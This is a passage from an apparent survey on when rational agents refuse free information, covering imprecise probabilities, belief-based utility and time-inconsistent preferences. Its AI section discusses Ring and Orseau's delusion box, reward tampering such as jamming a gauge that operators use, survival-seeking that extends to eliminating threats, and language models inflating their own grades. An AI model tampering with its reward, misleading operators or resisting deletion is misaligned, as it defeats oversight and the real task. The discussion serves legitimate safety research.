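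Pedersen and Wheeler explain in *Demystifying Dilation* that dilation can't happen if the agent knows that the event and the signal are statistically independent. News about an unrelated ball can unsettle the agent's view of a fair coin because, although the coin is independent of the ball, the agent doesn't know whether it is independent of the match. Pedersen and Wheeler argue that the most startling published examples of dilation blur this distinction. Dividing the probability of "heads and match" by the product of their separate probabilities measures the dependence. The result is 2g, which could be anything from 0 to 2 and equals 1 (independence) only if the urn is evenly mixed.

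They credit Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld with discovering dilation while responding to Good's 1967 theorem. Some critics think dilation shows that sets of probabilities are the wrong way to model belief. The philosopher Henry Kyburg kept imprecise probabilities but had agents always use the most precise estimate available. Such an agent would still give heads a probability of ½ and take the bet, but it would no longer be conditionalizing.

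### Rejecting the theory or accepting the refusal

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, treat information aversion as a reason to reject theories in which Ellsberg's choices are rational. They use a test that Gilboa and Schmeidler suggested, in which a choice is rational if the person wouldn't regret it after seeing it analysed. They think people would find Ellsberg's choices embarrassing once they saw what the same preferences imply about choices over time, even though the choices can look sensible as one-off bets.

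Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* restates their example. The agent must choose between betting on "black or yellow" and betting on "red or yellow" in Ellsberg's urn, either now or after learning whether the ball is yellow. If it chooses now, it takes "red or yellow", worth $6.67. If it waits and the ball is yellow, both bets win. If the ball isn't yellow, the probability of black lies between 1/3 and 1, so the agent bets on black. Waiting therefore gives it the payoffs of "black or yellow", which it currently values at $3.33, so it would pay up to $3.33 to choose without the news. This isn't a case of dilation, because learning that the ball is yellow would remove all uncertainty about the bets. A maxmin agent can want to avoid evidence even if only one possible finding would leave it less sure.

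Siniscalchi replies that by choosing now, the agent gives up information but also secures the bet it currently prefers. Testing whether it dislikes information as such would require letting it commit in advance to what it will do after each finding. It could then commit to ignoring the news, so the news could never make it worse off. On this view, the agent avoids the information only as a way to commit itself to its current choice.

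A variant of the example separates the two effects. Suppose the agent must choose between betting on "black or yellow" and betting on red alone. Without news, it picks "black or yellow", worth $3.33. If it could commit to a plan, it would bet on "black or yellow" if it learned that the ball was yellow, and on red otherwise. This plan wins on red or yellow and is worth $6.67, so the information is worth $3.33. But an agent that can't commit will switch to black when it learns that the ball isn't yellow. It then wins on black or yellow, as it would have without the news, so its inability to commit cancels the full value of the information.

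Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the appeal to commitment. They argue that a smoker has good reason to flush away the cigarettes because reflection won't remove the craving, whereas an agent can change its way of thinking about uncertainty, which it made up to help it decide. Siniscalchi agrees that an agent who disliked the choices its model led to could drop the model. But he answers that if the agent has thought the matter through and kept its preferences, theorists who object are only expressing their own taste for consistency.

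An ambiguity-averse agent could also avoid the problem by sticking to its original plan, as a resolute agent does. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that its choices would then depend on sunk costs. Suppose the agent can bet on black or on red, and can first pay $3 to have either bet also win on yellow. Its best plan is to pay and then bet on red, which is worth $6.67 − $3 = $3.67. If it doesn't pay, its best plan is to bet on black, worth $3.33. So after learning that the ball isn't yellow, it bets on red if it has paid and on black if it hasn't, though the payment no longer affects what either bet can win. Siniscalchi shares some of this unease but denies that the approach is incoherent. He argues that a theory can fully do only two of three things: allow every attitude to ambiguity, make choices depend only on what can still happen, and have agents willingly carry out their plans.

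Siniscalchi's account explains the refusal well, but as in Wakker's set-up, an agent that cannot commit will still pay to avoid the information. Whether people keep ambiguity-averse preferences after reflection is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, found that explaining the decision more fully moved people toward the choices that models of ambiguity aversion predict, which is evidence against the idea that people would abandon those choices out of embarrassment.

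Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that people learn to distrust bets whose odds an opponent could manipulate, and wrongly apply this habit in laboratory experiments. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* lends some support to this kind of explanation. In a typical experiment, someone else knows the probabilities and the subject doesn't. When the experimenters removed this difference in knowledge but kept the ambiguity, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet. Some of what looks like ambiguity aversion may therefore be reluctance to bet against someone better informed.

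### Information that displaces other information

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the usual examples miscalculate the value of information because they assume the agent should judge both accepting and declining by the beliefs it had before the offer. Agreeing to hear a report changes what the agent expects to believe later. If its present beliefs must fit those expected beliefs, they may also change before the report arrives. Hill compares this to insurance, where buying a policy can change the chance of damage.

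Hill considers maxmin agents whose current preferences agree with those they expect to have in the situations they foresee. Let C be such an agent's set of probability functions just after it declines the information, and C(I) its set just after it accepts. Accepting is at least as good as declining in every possible decision if and only if C(I) is contained in C.

Hill's example is an investor in a drug company whose product may turn out regular, good or bad. As with Ellsberg's urn, the investor gives "regular" a probability of 1/3 and doesn't know how the remaining 2/3 divides between good and bad. The investor expects to learn whether the product is regular, and is then offered the chance to learn whether it is bad.

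If the investor receives the new report in addition to the expected one, they will learn exactly how the product turned out. The probability of "regular" stays at 1/3, the probability of "bad" lies between 2/9 and 4/9 in Hill's numbers, and the investor never has a reason to decline the new report. If the new report replaces the expected one, the probability of "regular" may no longer be exactly 1/3. In Hill's version of this case, it ranges from 2/15 to 4/5.

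Suppose the investor can bet on "regular" or on "good", and a correct bet pays $10 million. After declining the report, betting on "regular" is worth $3.33 million. After accepting, the probability of "bad" could be as high as 3/5, and the probability of "regular" if the product isn't bad could be as low as 1/3. The best the investor can count on is then 2/5 × 1/3 × $10 million, or about $1.33 million, so the investor declines. Hill concludes that such an agent turns down information only when it would displace other information the agent expected, in which case the information isn't free.

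This works well for the investor but less well for the coin. Suppose an agent meets Hill's consistency condition and expects its probability for heads to range from 0 to 1 after either message. Then as soon as it agrees to listen, its probability for heads must already range from 0 to 1, even though it knows the coin is fair. C(I) is then much larger than C, so Hill's theorem allows the agent to refuse, but it is hard to say what other information about the coin the agent would be giving up. Hill can reply that the agent needn't update in this way, since there is always some response to an offer of information under which accepting does no harm. That reply defends ambiguity aversion in general, but it doesn't help an agent that conditionalizes every function in its set.

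### Rules that oblige and rules that permit

Good's theorem still applies to each probability function in the set taken alone. With g = 0.9, for instance, an expected-utility maximizer would bet after a match and decline otherwise, averaging ½ × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.1 for betting without the message. Why, then, would the agent refuse a message that an expected-utility maximizer using any one of these functions would accept?

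Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain this by treating the set as a committee whose members share the same goals. In the coin example, a member who is sure that the ball is green wants to bet only after a match, and one who is sure that it is white wants to bet only after a mismatch. Each would want to hear the message if that member alone decided what to do next. But under the maxmin rule, the committee judges the bet by whichever member expects the least from it, so it will decline the bet whatever it hears. All the members can foresee this, so they vote not to hear the message.

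Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule. It excludes an option only if some alternative has higher expected utility on every probability function in the set. After either message about the coin, the rule allows the agent to bet and also allows it to decline, so the agent can't predict which it will do. For the member who is sure of green, hearing the message could turn out to be worth any of four amounts:

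| What the agent does after hearing | Value if the ball is certainly green |
|---|---|
| Bets only after a match | 0.3 |
| Bets after either message | 0.1 |
| Never bets | 0 |
| Bets only after a mismatch | −0.2 |

Paying a small amount d not to hear is worth 0.1 − d, which falls within this range. Bradley and Steele exclude an option in such cases only if, for every member, the option's best possible value is below the worst possible value of some alternative. Neither hearing nor paying meets that condition, so the agent may do either.

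They prove that this rule never requires an agent to avoid free evidence. After each finding, the agent might choose whatever any one member of the committee would choose, because an option that is best for one member can't be worse than another option for all of them. The possible values of learning therefore include the value that member would get if it were in charge. By Good's theorem, that value is at least as high as the value of not learning, so the rule can't exclude learning in favor of not learning.

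Bradley and Steele start from the view that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, but settle on the weaker requirement that avoiding it should never be the only permissible choice. They don't think a theory of imprecise belief can satisfy a stronger requirement. A theory that ranks all options but violates independence will sometimes require an agent to avoid free evidence, as Wakker's argument shows, and a theory that leaves some options unranked will sometimes allow it.

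In the coin example, the rule even allows the agent to pay up to 0.3 to avoid hearing the message, which is three times as much as the maxmin agent would pay and more than the bet itself is worth. The agent must also choose among the options the rule allows, and if it chooses the one with the best worst case, it will refuse the message, as the maxmin agent does. The result shows that imprecise probabilities don't by themselves force an agent to avoid evidence, but it gives little assurance about what a particular agent will do.

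Das (2022), in *Credal imprecision and the value of evidence*, argues that free evidence can be bad for an imprecise agent when its updating rule violates a weak reflection principle. Reflection principles require, roughly, that an agent's present beliefs fit the beliefs it expects to have after an inquiry. The agent with the coin seems to violate this, because it gives heads a probability of exactly ½ while knowing that its probabilities will soon range from 0 to 1 whatever it hears. If the agent then judges each choice only by its beliefs at the time, gathering and using the evidence can be irrational. Das proposes instead a norm that governs choices over time, under which an imprecise agent can always rationally use free evidence.

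### Do people avoid such signals?

In *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019) tested 91 Princeton undergraduates in an experiment much like the coin example. Subjects could win $20 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. A computer then reported the ball's colour, either truthfully or reversed, depending on a chip drawn from a bag with an unknown mix of two colours. A maxmin agent that conditionalizes every probability function in its set should value the bet less after either report and be willing to give something up to avoid the report.

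The experimenters measured the guaranteed amount of money each subject considered as good as the bet, with and without the report. They also offered the report together with changes to the prize, from $5 less to $5 more. They dropped two subjects who gave nonsensical answers and classified the rest by how much each subject valued bets on urns with known mixes compared with unknown mixes.

| | Ambiguity-averse (35 people) | Neutral (37) | Ambiguity-seeking (17) |
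|---|---|---|---|
| Valued the bet less after the report | 31% | 3% | 12% |
| Valued it the same | 57% | 68% | 29% |
| Valued it more | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| Gave up a larger prize to avoid the report | 37% | 43% | 18% |
| Put no value on the report | 51% | 51% | 65% |
| Accepted a smaller prize to get the report | 11% | 5% | 18% |

Most ambiguity-averse subjects didn't change their valuation, and about half were indifferent to getting the report. Another 37% gave something up to avoid it, as the theory predicts, but avoidance was slightly more common among ambiguity-neutral subjects, for whom the theory predicts none. Some people therefore probably avoided the report for other reasons, such as not wanting to deal with a confusing message. Subjects who were more ambiguity-averse also didn't value the report less. The groups are small, and the method counted values within five cents of zero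 as zero, so the study could have missed a weak effect. The published version, *Ambiguous information and dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2023), reports the same main finding.

Ambiguous messages can still affect people. When the urn itself had an unknown mix, 34% of the ambiguity-averse subjects valued the bet more after the report and 17% valued it less. The theory makes no general prediction for this case because the report can widen or narrow the range of probabilities. Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022), in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, also studied messages of unknown reliability. According to Shishkin and Ortoleva, an earlier version of that work found that people's reactions varied with their attitude to ambiguity, but its design couldn't test for dilation.

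Shishkin and Ortoleva offer two explanations for their main result. People may update in a way that doesn't produce dilation, for example by planning their bets in advance and sticking to the plan. Or they may choose not to process a message that could only hurt them. The second explanation fits the fact that ambiguity-seeking subjects, who should welcome the extra uncertainty, did react to the report. It also fits Bradley and Steele's remark that a sensible person would ignore useless evidence rather than pay to avoid it. A maxmin agent that automatically conditionalizes on everything it hears can't ignore a message, so it has a reason to pay to avoid it, which most of these subjects apparently lacked.

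## Agents whose objective depends on what they believe or observe

Risk-weighted and ambiguity-averse agents care only about outcomes, and they refuse evidence because of how they weigh probabilities. Other agents care about their own beliefs or sensor readings. A patient may dread a diagnosis as well as the disease, and a robot meant to fill a tank may get its reward from the gauge reading.

Good's theorem doesn't cover these agents, because news changes the value of their situation even if they do nothing with it. Wakker set such cases aside because the news isn't free for the agent. But a doctor who cares only about the disease, or a robot's designer who cares only about the tank, would count the news as free, so these agents will look information-averse to them.

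### Utility from beliefs

Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, developed a theory of agents that care when they find things out. If a coin toss determines the payoff of a bet that pays out tomorrow, an expected-utility maximizer with nothing to decide in the meantime doesn't care whether the toss happens today or tomorrow. Kreps and Porteus's agents can prefer one or the other, and no single utility function over payoffs can represent that preference.

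Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extend expected utility theory to people who have feelings about an outcome before they know what it is. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, explain how such feelings can lead someone to refuse a medical test. Refusing doesn't prevent the disease and may rule out treatment, but it spares the person the anxiety of having a diagnosis without knowing how the illness will develop.

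Caring about beliefs differs slightly from caring about when information arrives. In *Random Evolving Lotteries and Intrinsic Preference for Information*, Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2016) describe a patient waiting for the result of a genetic test that works only in people with a certain blood enzyme. The patient can find out a week early whether they have the enzyme, which on its own is no evidence about their health. For a patient who cares only about what they believe about their health, finding out early makes no difference. Under Kreps and Porteus's theory, it may matter to the patient, because they would learn sooner whether the genetic test will be informative.

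### Why curvature decides the matter

Suppose an agent is waiting for news that will be either good or bad. It believes the news will be good with probability p, and holding that belief gives it utility √p. If p is ½, not knowing gives it utility √½, or about 0.71. If it finds out, p becomes 1 or 0, so its average utility is 0.50. The agent will therefore look only if knowing the news would let it make choices that raise its expected utility by more than about 0.21.

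The square root matters here because its graph bends downward. An agent that conditionalizes can't expect news to move its probability up or down on average, since the possible new probabilities average out to the old one. News therefore only spreads its beliefs out. Write G for the good outcome and v for the function that turns a probability into utility. If v is concave, meaning that its graph bends downward, then

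$$\sum_E p(E)\,v\big(p(G\mid E)\big)\ \le\ v\big(p(G)\big).$$

If the graph bends upward, the inequality reverses. With v(p) = p², not knowing is worth 0.25 and knowing is still worth 0.50, so the agent would give up as much as 0.25 for information it can't use. With v(p) = p, the agent is indifferent between knowing and not knowing.

When the agent also has a decision to make, the two effects add up. The value of its best option, plotted against probability, never bends downward, as the graph of the horse race showed, but the pleasure it takes in its beliefs may. The agent looks if the expected gain from a better decision is larger than the expected loss of pleasure. The weather forecast was worth 0.25 to the bettor. If the bettor also enjoyed the prospect of sunshine according to the square-root rule, the forecast would reduce that enjoyment by 0.21 on average, and the bettor would still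 listen, for a net gain of 0.04.

A vague report lowers the square-root agent's utility much less than a definite one does. A report that moves the agent's belief from ½ to either 0.6 or 0.4 lowers its utility by less than 0.004 on average. The agent might therefore read a summary but refuse to open the complete log, the reverse of what the risk-weighted agent did with L1 and L2.

Gul and colleagues prove that any agent that adds up its utility from beliefs over time always prefers earlier news if v is convex (bends upward) and later news if v is concave. No such agent can want news immediately or not at all. In a later version of the paper, Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2020) also let the best and worst moments of the wait carry extra weight. An agent can then want more news after good news and less after bad, as some investors seem to when deciding whether to check their accounts.

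The concave version predicts more avoidance than people show. Golman and colleagues point to an experiment in which participants paid to learn something that couldn't affect which choice was best. They also report an objection from Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler that, in models of this type, whether someone dislikes information doesn't depend on what they already believe. The square-root agent, for instance, dislikes a definite answer at every p between 0 and 1, but people tend to avoid news more when they expect it to be bad. Golman and Loewenstein's model addresses this by adding attention. In it, surprising news draws attention to a belief and makes that belief count for more, so confirming a suspicion can hurt even someone who was already fairly sure.

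Golman and colleagues argue that how people feel about their beliefs is a legitimate part of their welfare. That seems right for a patient, but it is harder to see why anyone would want a tank-filling robot to have such feelings. A designer can still produce similar behaviour by accident.

### The delusion box

Designers often reward a machine for what it observes, because observations are easier to score than the state of the world. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what a very capable agent would do if it could change its own observations. They modelled the agent on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised mathematical agent, which considers every computable environment it might be in and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run AIXI, so the analysis is about what an objective favours rather than what a particular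 machine will manage to do.

The delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent can send the box a program, which the box runs on the incoming observation before the agent receives it. Ring and Orseau consider four agents that differ in what they maximize.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward signal it observes | Yes, to overwrite the reward |
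| Goal-seeking | Observations that match its goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to fake those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correctly predicting its next observation | Yes, to make observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

The reward-seeking agent sets the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r its average reward if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P, while not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. So the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 1/2, this threshold is 2/3.

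The goal-seeking agent needs less confidence that the box exists before trying to use it, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If real work would take ten steps and the box can fake the right observation in one, the agent will try the box even if it thinks the box has only a 1 in 500 chance of existing.

The prediction-seeking agent makes mistakes when predicting the real world, so it programs the box to produce a sequence it can predict perfectly. The knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to do this, since it learns nothing about the world by watching the output of its own program. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that if the box could generate truly random observations, the knowledge-seeking agent would keep being surprised and might prefer the box to the real world.

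Ring and Orseau defined all of these agents' utilities in terms of observations, but only the prediction-seeking agent has a reason to avoid true observations as such, since each one might show that it predicted wrongly. The goal-seeking agent blinds itself as a side effect of faking success. The reward-seeking agent is an ordinary case of an agent pursuing a badly specified reward. It overwrites one number and can still observe everything else.

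The difference matters once the environment can alter or delete the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that the reward-seeking agent then behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive, so it has good reason to keep track of threats to the box and to itself. The goal-seeking agent might first seek safety, perhaps by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and then blind itself. The prediction-seeking agent must choose between learning about dangers and avoiding errors. An agent that cares about survival may also stop exploring. If it comes to believe that an action would get its code deleted, it will never try that action again, so it will never find out whether the danger has passed.

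Ring and Orseau present these as arguments, not full proofs. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. This is a strange recommendation, because an agent whose only objective is knowledge has no reason to fill the tank.

The reward-seeking case is easy to simulate. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, includes a grid with one tile that lets the agent modify its sensors so that they always report a reward of about 10¹⁶. This illustrates what maximizing an observed reward implies, but it isn't evidence that a system trained on some other task would learn to seek such a tile.

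### Utility over states of the world

The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for the state of the world instead of the observation. Suppose the robot can work, which gives an 80% chance of a full tank, or jam the gauge at "full", which leaves a 10% chance that the tank is full. The gauge is accurate unless jammed. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for a reading of "full", its expected reward is 0.8 for working and 1 for jamming. If it gets the reward for a full tank instead, its expected reward is 0.8 for working and 0.1 for jamming. The gauge is now useful to the robot, because an accurate reading could show that the tank needs more water. If the robot maximizes expected utility and meets Good's other conditions, his theorem applies again, and the robot never has a reason to blind itself. It also has no reason to jam a gauge that its operators also rely on, unless misleading them would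 help it get the tank filled.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to build such an agent. It first infers a model of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It then computes its utility from the hidden states z in that model, weighted by how probable they are given the history:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h)\,u(h,z).$$

Hibbard compares this with caring about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their well-being from that belief. He wants them to be well, and for that he needs to know how they are, so he would avoid a delusion about them.

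The history has to include the agent's actions. A reading of "full" is good evidence about the tank unless the robot has jammed the gauge, in which case it is no evidence. A robot that ignored its own actions would trust the jammed gauge, so it could again score well by jamming it.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent can interfere with its reward. It can change the function that computes the reward, or corrupt the information that goes into that function, as the robot does when it jams the gauge. The paper describes design principles that together remove the incentive for both. According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), one of these is to define the objective on a belief about the state rather than on the observation.

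When an agent's objective depends on its beliefs, the curvature of that objective again affects whether the agent gains from information. If the robot's score is the probability it will later give to a full tank, it can't expect to raise that score by jamming the gauge, provided it remembers what it did and conditionalizes. But suppose a coding system gets full credit whenever it is at least 90% confident that its program works, and none otherwise. If it is 92% confident, a conclusive test would leave it at 100% with probability 0.92 and at zero otherwise, so testing would lower its expected credit from 1 to 0.92. If it is 85% confident, the same test would raise its expected credit from 0 to 0.85. The system therefore has a reason to test until it crosses the threshold and to avoid testing after that. Golman and colleagues describe a similar effect, from work by Botond Kőszegi, in people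 who sort evidence into broad verdicts. Someone who has only just reached a favourable verdict has little to gain from more evidence and a good deal to lose.

An objective that scores the agent's later beliefs also fails if the agent can erase its memory of tampering, because it would later believe the false reading. An agent that chooses actions by what its present model predicts about the tank is safer, because erasing the memory wouldn't change how full the tank is.

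Even then, the agent needs a reasonably accurate model. Hibbard supports the proposal with two examples but no general proof that such agents avoid deluding themselves. A designer also has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model, for instance with text or pictures of the people it should look after. If nothing in the learned model matches the description, the agent fails or keeps searching. A designer who knows nothing about the environment has nothing to describe. Hibbard also has the agent pursue a separate training objective until its model is good enough, so the protection is missing at first. A wrong model can also be dangerous without any tampering. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

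It is unclear how far the remedy applies to large language models, which have to infer the state of the world from text and other raw inputs. The guarantee in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* about an AI's care for others holds only if the AI's decisions depend on a suitable internal description of the situation. Whether a large model forms such a description is an open question, according to the paper.

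### Language models and their own reward

Researchers often call tampering with one's own reward "wireheading", after rats that neglected food to keep activating a wire in their brains. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) derives conditions under which manipulating a measurement always beats doing the task, and looks for the behaviour in language models that grade their own work. The experimenters kept the grading process the same and varied whether the grade controlled the reward. The models inflated their grades when those grades controlled the reward.

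This is the ordinary pursuit of a badly specified reward. The models were rewarded for high grades, so they gave themselves high grades. The result doesn't show that they preferred to avoid information about the quality of their work, because a model could inflate its grade while assessing the work quite accurately.

Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that no agent can do well in general if the reward it sees may differ from the true one. Two worlds can produce the same observed rewards and have opposite true ones, so an agent that sees only the rewards can't tell which world it is in and needs another source of evidence. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gives language models such a source, a single verified record, and asks them to diagnose the reward channel. The models were better at recognizing a corrupt channel than at clearing an honest one. The paper also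 finds a gap between knowing and doing. An earlier study found a similar gap in models that explained the right choice and then took the greedy one. These failures to use evidence don't show a preference about what to observe.

An experimenter could test for such a preference by giving the robot a second, accurate gauge that has no effect on its reward. A robot that seeks only high reward would have no reason to cover the new gauge, and might use it. A robot that gets utility from believing that the tank is full, according to something like the square-root rule, would give something up to keep the gauge covered. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) addresses the related problem of measuring whether a model seeks reward at all. A model could score high on such a measure and still have no preference for keeping the second gauge covered.

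## Agents whose preferences change over time

An agent has time-inconsistent preferences if it will later want to abandon the plan it now likes best. Such an agent may avoid free information because its later self will use that information to pursue different goals. This can happen even if the agent maximizes expected utility at every moment, assigns a single probability to every event and has no preferences about its own beliefs.

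The usual model in economics is quasi-hyperbolic discounting. In the version that *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) gives, the agent at date t maximizes

$$u(c_t)+\beta\sum_{s\ge 1}\delta^{s}\,u(c_{t+s}),$$

where u(c) is the utility of what it gets at each date. The factor δ shrinks a reward a little more for every day of delay. The factor β shrinks everything after the present by the same extra amount. Both lie between 0 and 1, and a β below 1 makes the agent biased toward the present.

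Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe the typical result. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Suppose β is ½, δ is 1 and each dollar is worth one unit. From a month away, β applies to both amounts, so the agent compares 50 with 55 and prefers to wait. When the first date arrives, β no longer applies to the $100, so the agent compares 100 with 55 and takes the $100. This reversal can't happen with δ alone, because bringing both dates closer multiplies both values by the same number.

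### A task that tomorrow's self may refuse

β is still ½ and δ is still 1. Doing a task lowers the agent's utility by 1 tomorrow and raises it by either 3 or 1.5 the day after, with equal probability. The agent can find out today which gain it would get, without losing any utility, and if it does, it will remember the answer tomorrow.

Tomorrow's self will count the full cost but only half the payoff. Today's self discounts both by β because both are in the future, so β doesn't affect whether the task is worth doing to today's self, and the last column leaves it out.

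| What tomorrow's self knows | Its value for doing the task | Does it do the task? | Value to today's self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the average payoff is 2.25) | 1.125 − 1 = 0.125 | Yes | 2.25 − 1 = 1.25 |
| The payoff is 3 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | Yes | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| The payoff is 1.5 | 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 | No | 0 |

Finding out is therefore worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1.00 to today's self, compared with 1.25 for not finding out. Today's self declines to find out because it wants the task done even if the task yields only 1.5.

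Good's proof doesn't apply here, because tomorrow's self picks the best option by its own utilities, which differ from those of today's self. This is much like one person choosing what another will learn. *Dynamic (In)Consistency and the Value of Information* (Jakobsen, 2017) models it this way, with one decision-maker ranking sources of information that a second will act on. Both maximize expected utility, but their utilities may differ.

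Tomorrow's self would want to know the payoff, because knowing it is worth ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 to that self, compared with 0.125 for going ahead without knowing. If the offer to reveal the payoff is still open tomorrow, the agent will accept it, even if today's self declines. Today's self would therefore give up as much as 0.25, on the scale of the last column, to have the offer withdrawn. If today's self already knew that the payoff was 1.5, it would have a reason to delete the record.

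If the possible payoffs are instead 4 and 0.5, the average is still 2.25, so an uninformed agent still does the task, and ignorance is still worth 1.25. But if the payoff is 0.5, today's self doesn't want the task done either. Finding out is now worth ½ × (4 − 1) = 1.5, so the agent wants to know.

The two selves disagree about doing the task only when its payoff is between 1 and 2. Below 1, neither wants to do it, and above 2, both do. Today's self has a reason to avoid news only if tomorrow's self would do the task without it and the news might reveal a payoff between 1 and 2. If tomorrow's self would refuse the task without news, learning the exact payoff can only help today's self, because tomorrow's self would change its mind only for a payoff above 2, when today's self also wants the task done.

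### Strategic ignorance

*Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) studies an agent that repeatedly decides whether to consume something that may harm it later. The agent doesn't know how bad the harm is, but can learn about it for free. It can't commit to what it will later consume or learn, so the paper models its successive selves as players in a game. In some equilibria, each self stops learning once its beliefs reach certain values.

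The numbers from the task illustrate this. Every day the agent can have a treat that is worth 1 at once and brings a loss of either 3 or 1.5 the next day. The loss is the same every time, and the agent initially thinks the two amounts are equally likely. Let β be ½ again, and let δ be close enough to 1 to ignore over a few days. An uninformed self abstains because half the expected loss of 2.25 is more than 1. A self that knows the loss is 1.5 has the treat, for a net gain of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. But it would rather its later selves abstained, because each of their treats is worth ½ × (1 − 1.5) = −0.25 to it.

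If today's self finds out that the cost is 1.5, it gains 0.25 from its own treat and loses about 0.25 for each later day on which it will have another. With two or more such days ahead, it would prefer that no self ever found out. Ignorance can then last, because each self will stay ignorant if it expects later selves to do the same.

In another equilibrium, the agent looks at once. If today's self expects tomorrow's self to look anyway, it may as well look first and enjoy its own treat. Every self is then worse off than if none had looked. Carrillo and Mariotti prove more generally that, in their model, every equilibrium with strategic ignorance is better for all the selves than the one in which the agent learns everything.

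In the treat example, the agent stays ignorant only if there is no known last day. On a known last day, it would look, since no later self could misuse the answer. The self on the day before would expect this and look too, and so on back to the start. An agent with a fixed deadline might therefore behave quite differently from one that expects to continue indefinitely.

The agent stops learning only when its current belief already makes it abstain. Without further news, it abstains if it thinks the chance of the higher cost is above ⅓, since the expected cost is then more than 2. Above ⅓, definite news could change its behavior only by ending its restraint, so it stops looking for it. Below ⅓, it has the treat every day. News of the higher cost would make it stop, so it still wants to find out.

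As a result, the agent may permanently overestimate the cost but never permanently underestimate it. If the true cost is 1.5, for example, it may go on believing indefinitely that the cost is probably 3. *The value of information when preferences are dynamically inconsistent* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2000) reviews this literature and also concludes that strategic ignorance systematically biases what agents think their payoffs are. When the danger is procrastination, the bias can be toward optimism. *Entry Mistakes, Entrepreneurial Boldness and Optimism* (Brocas and Carrillo, 1999) argues that time-inconsistent entrepreneurs may do best to stay optimistic so that they don't keep putting off an investment. Similarly, the agent with the task goes ahead only while it thinks the payoff may be 3.

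### When waiting for news pays

The review also covers agents that receive information whether or not they ask for it. In *A Theory of Haste with Applications to Construction of Nuclear Power Plants*, Brocas and Carrillo consider an irreversible investment with an uncertain immediate benefit and a delayed cost. The information revealed by postponing the investment has negative value if there is only a little of it and positive value if there is a lot, in which case the agent starts only projects whose benefits exceed their costs.

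Suppose an agent can invest today or tomorrow. The investment has an immediate benefit that averages 1.4 and a cost of 3 the following day. With β = ½, investing today is worth 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1, so today's self would rather never invest. If no news is coming, tomorrow's self won't invest either, so waiting is worth 0.

Now suppose that overnight news will move the expected benefit to either 1.6 or 1.2, with equal probability. At 1.6, tomorrow's self will invest, because 1.6 exceeds 1.5. Today's self values that investment at ½ × (1.6 − 3) = −0.7, so with a 50% chance of it happening, waiting is worth −0.35. Today's self therefore invests immediately, for a smaller loss of 0.1. It makes an investment it doesn't want to stop its later self from making the same one with slightly better information.

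If the news will instead reveal whether the benefit is 7 (probability 1/5) or 0, the average is still 1.4, but tomorrow's self will invest only if the benefit is 7. Waiting is then worth ½ × 1/5 × (7 − 3) = 0.4, so the agent waits. Unlike the risk-weighted agent, a time-inconsistent agent may also turn down a report that removes all uncertainty, as it does in the task example.

### Similar behaviour with other causes

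Kuehn and Wambach, in *Breakdown of Will and the Value of Information*, use time-inconsistent preferences to explain why people refuse free genetic tests. In their model, people develop strategies to resist their own short-sightedness, and news of a serious illness can make those strategies collapse. An agent that gets utility from its beliefs may refuse the same test, so refusal alone doesn't show which explanation applies. One way to tell them apart is to offer the test when it can't affect any later decision. Someone who dreads the diagnosis would still have a reason to refuse, even though someone who only distrusts their later self would not.

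*Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58% of the subjects ignored free information about calories. Subjects at risk ate significantly more calories as a result. This is nearly the opposite of self-discipline, because the ignorance benefits the person who is about to eat. Present bias alone can't explain it, because someone choosing a meal now who cared only about the taste and the later harm would never lose by knowing the calories. The paper's model therefore adds an aversion to guilt, and ignorance reduces the guilt. Some of the 58% may just not have cared about calories.

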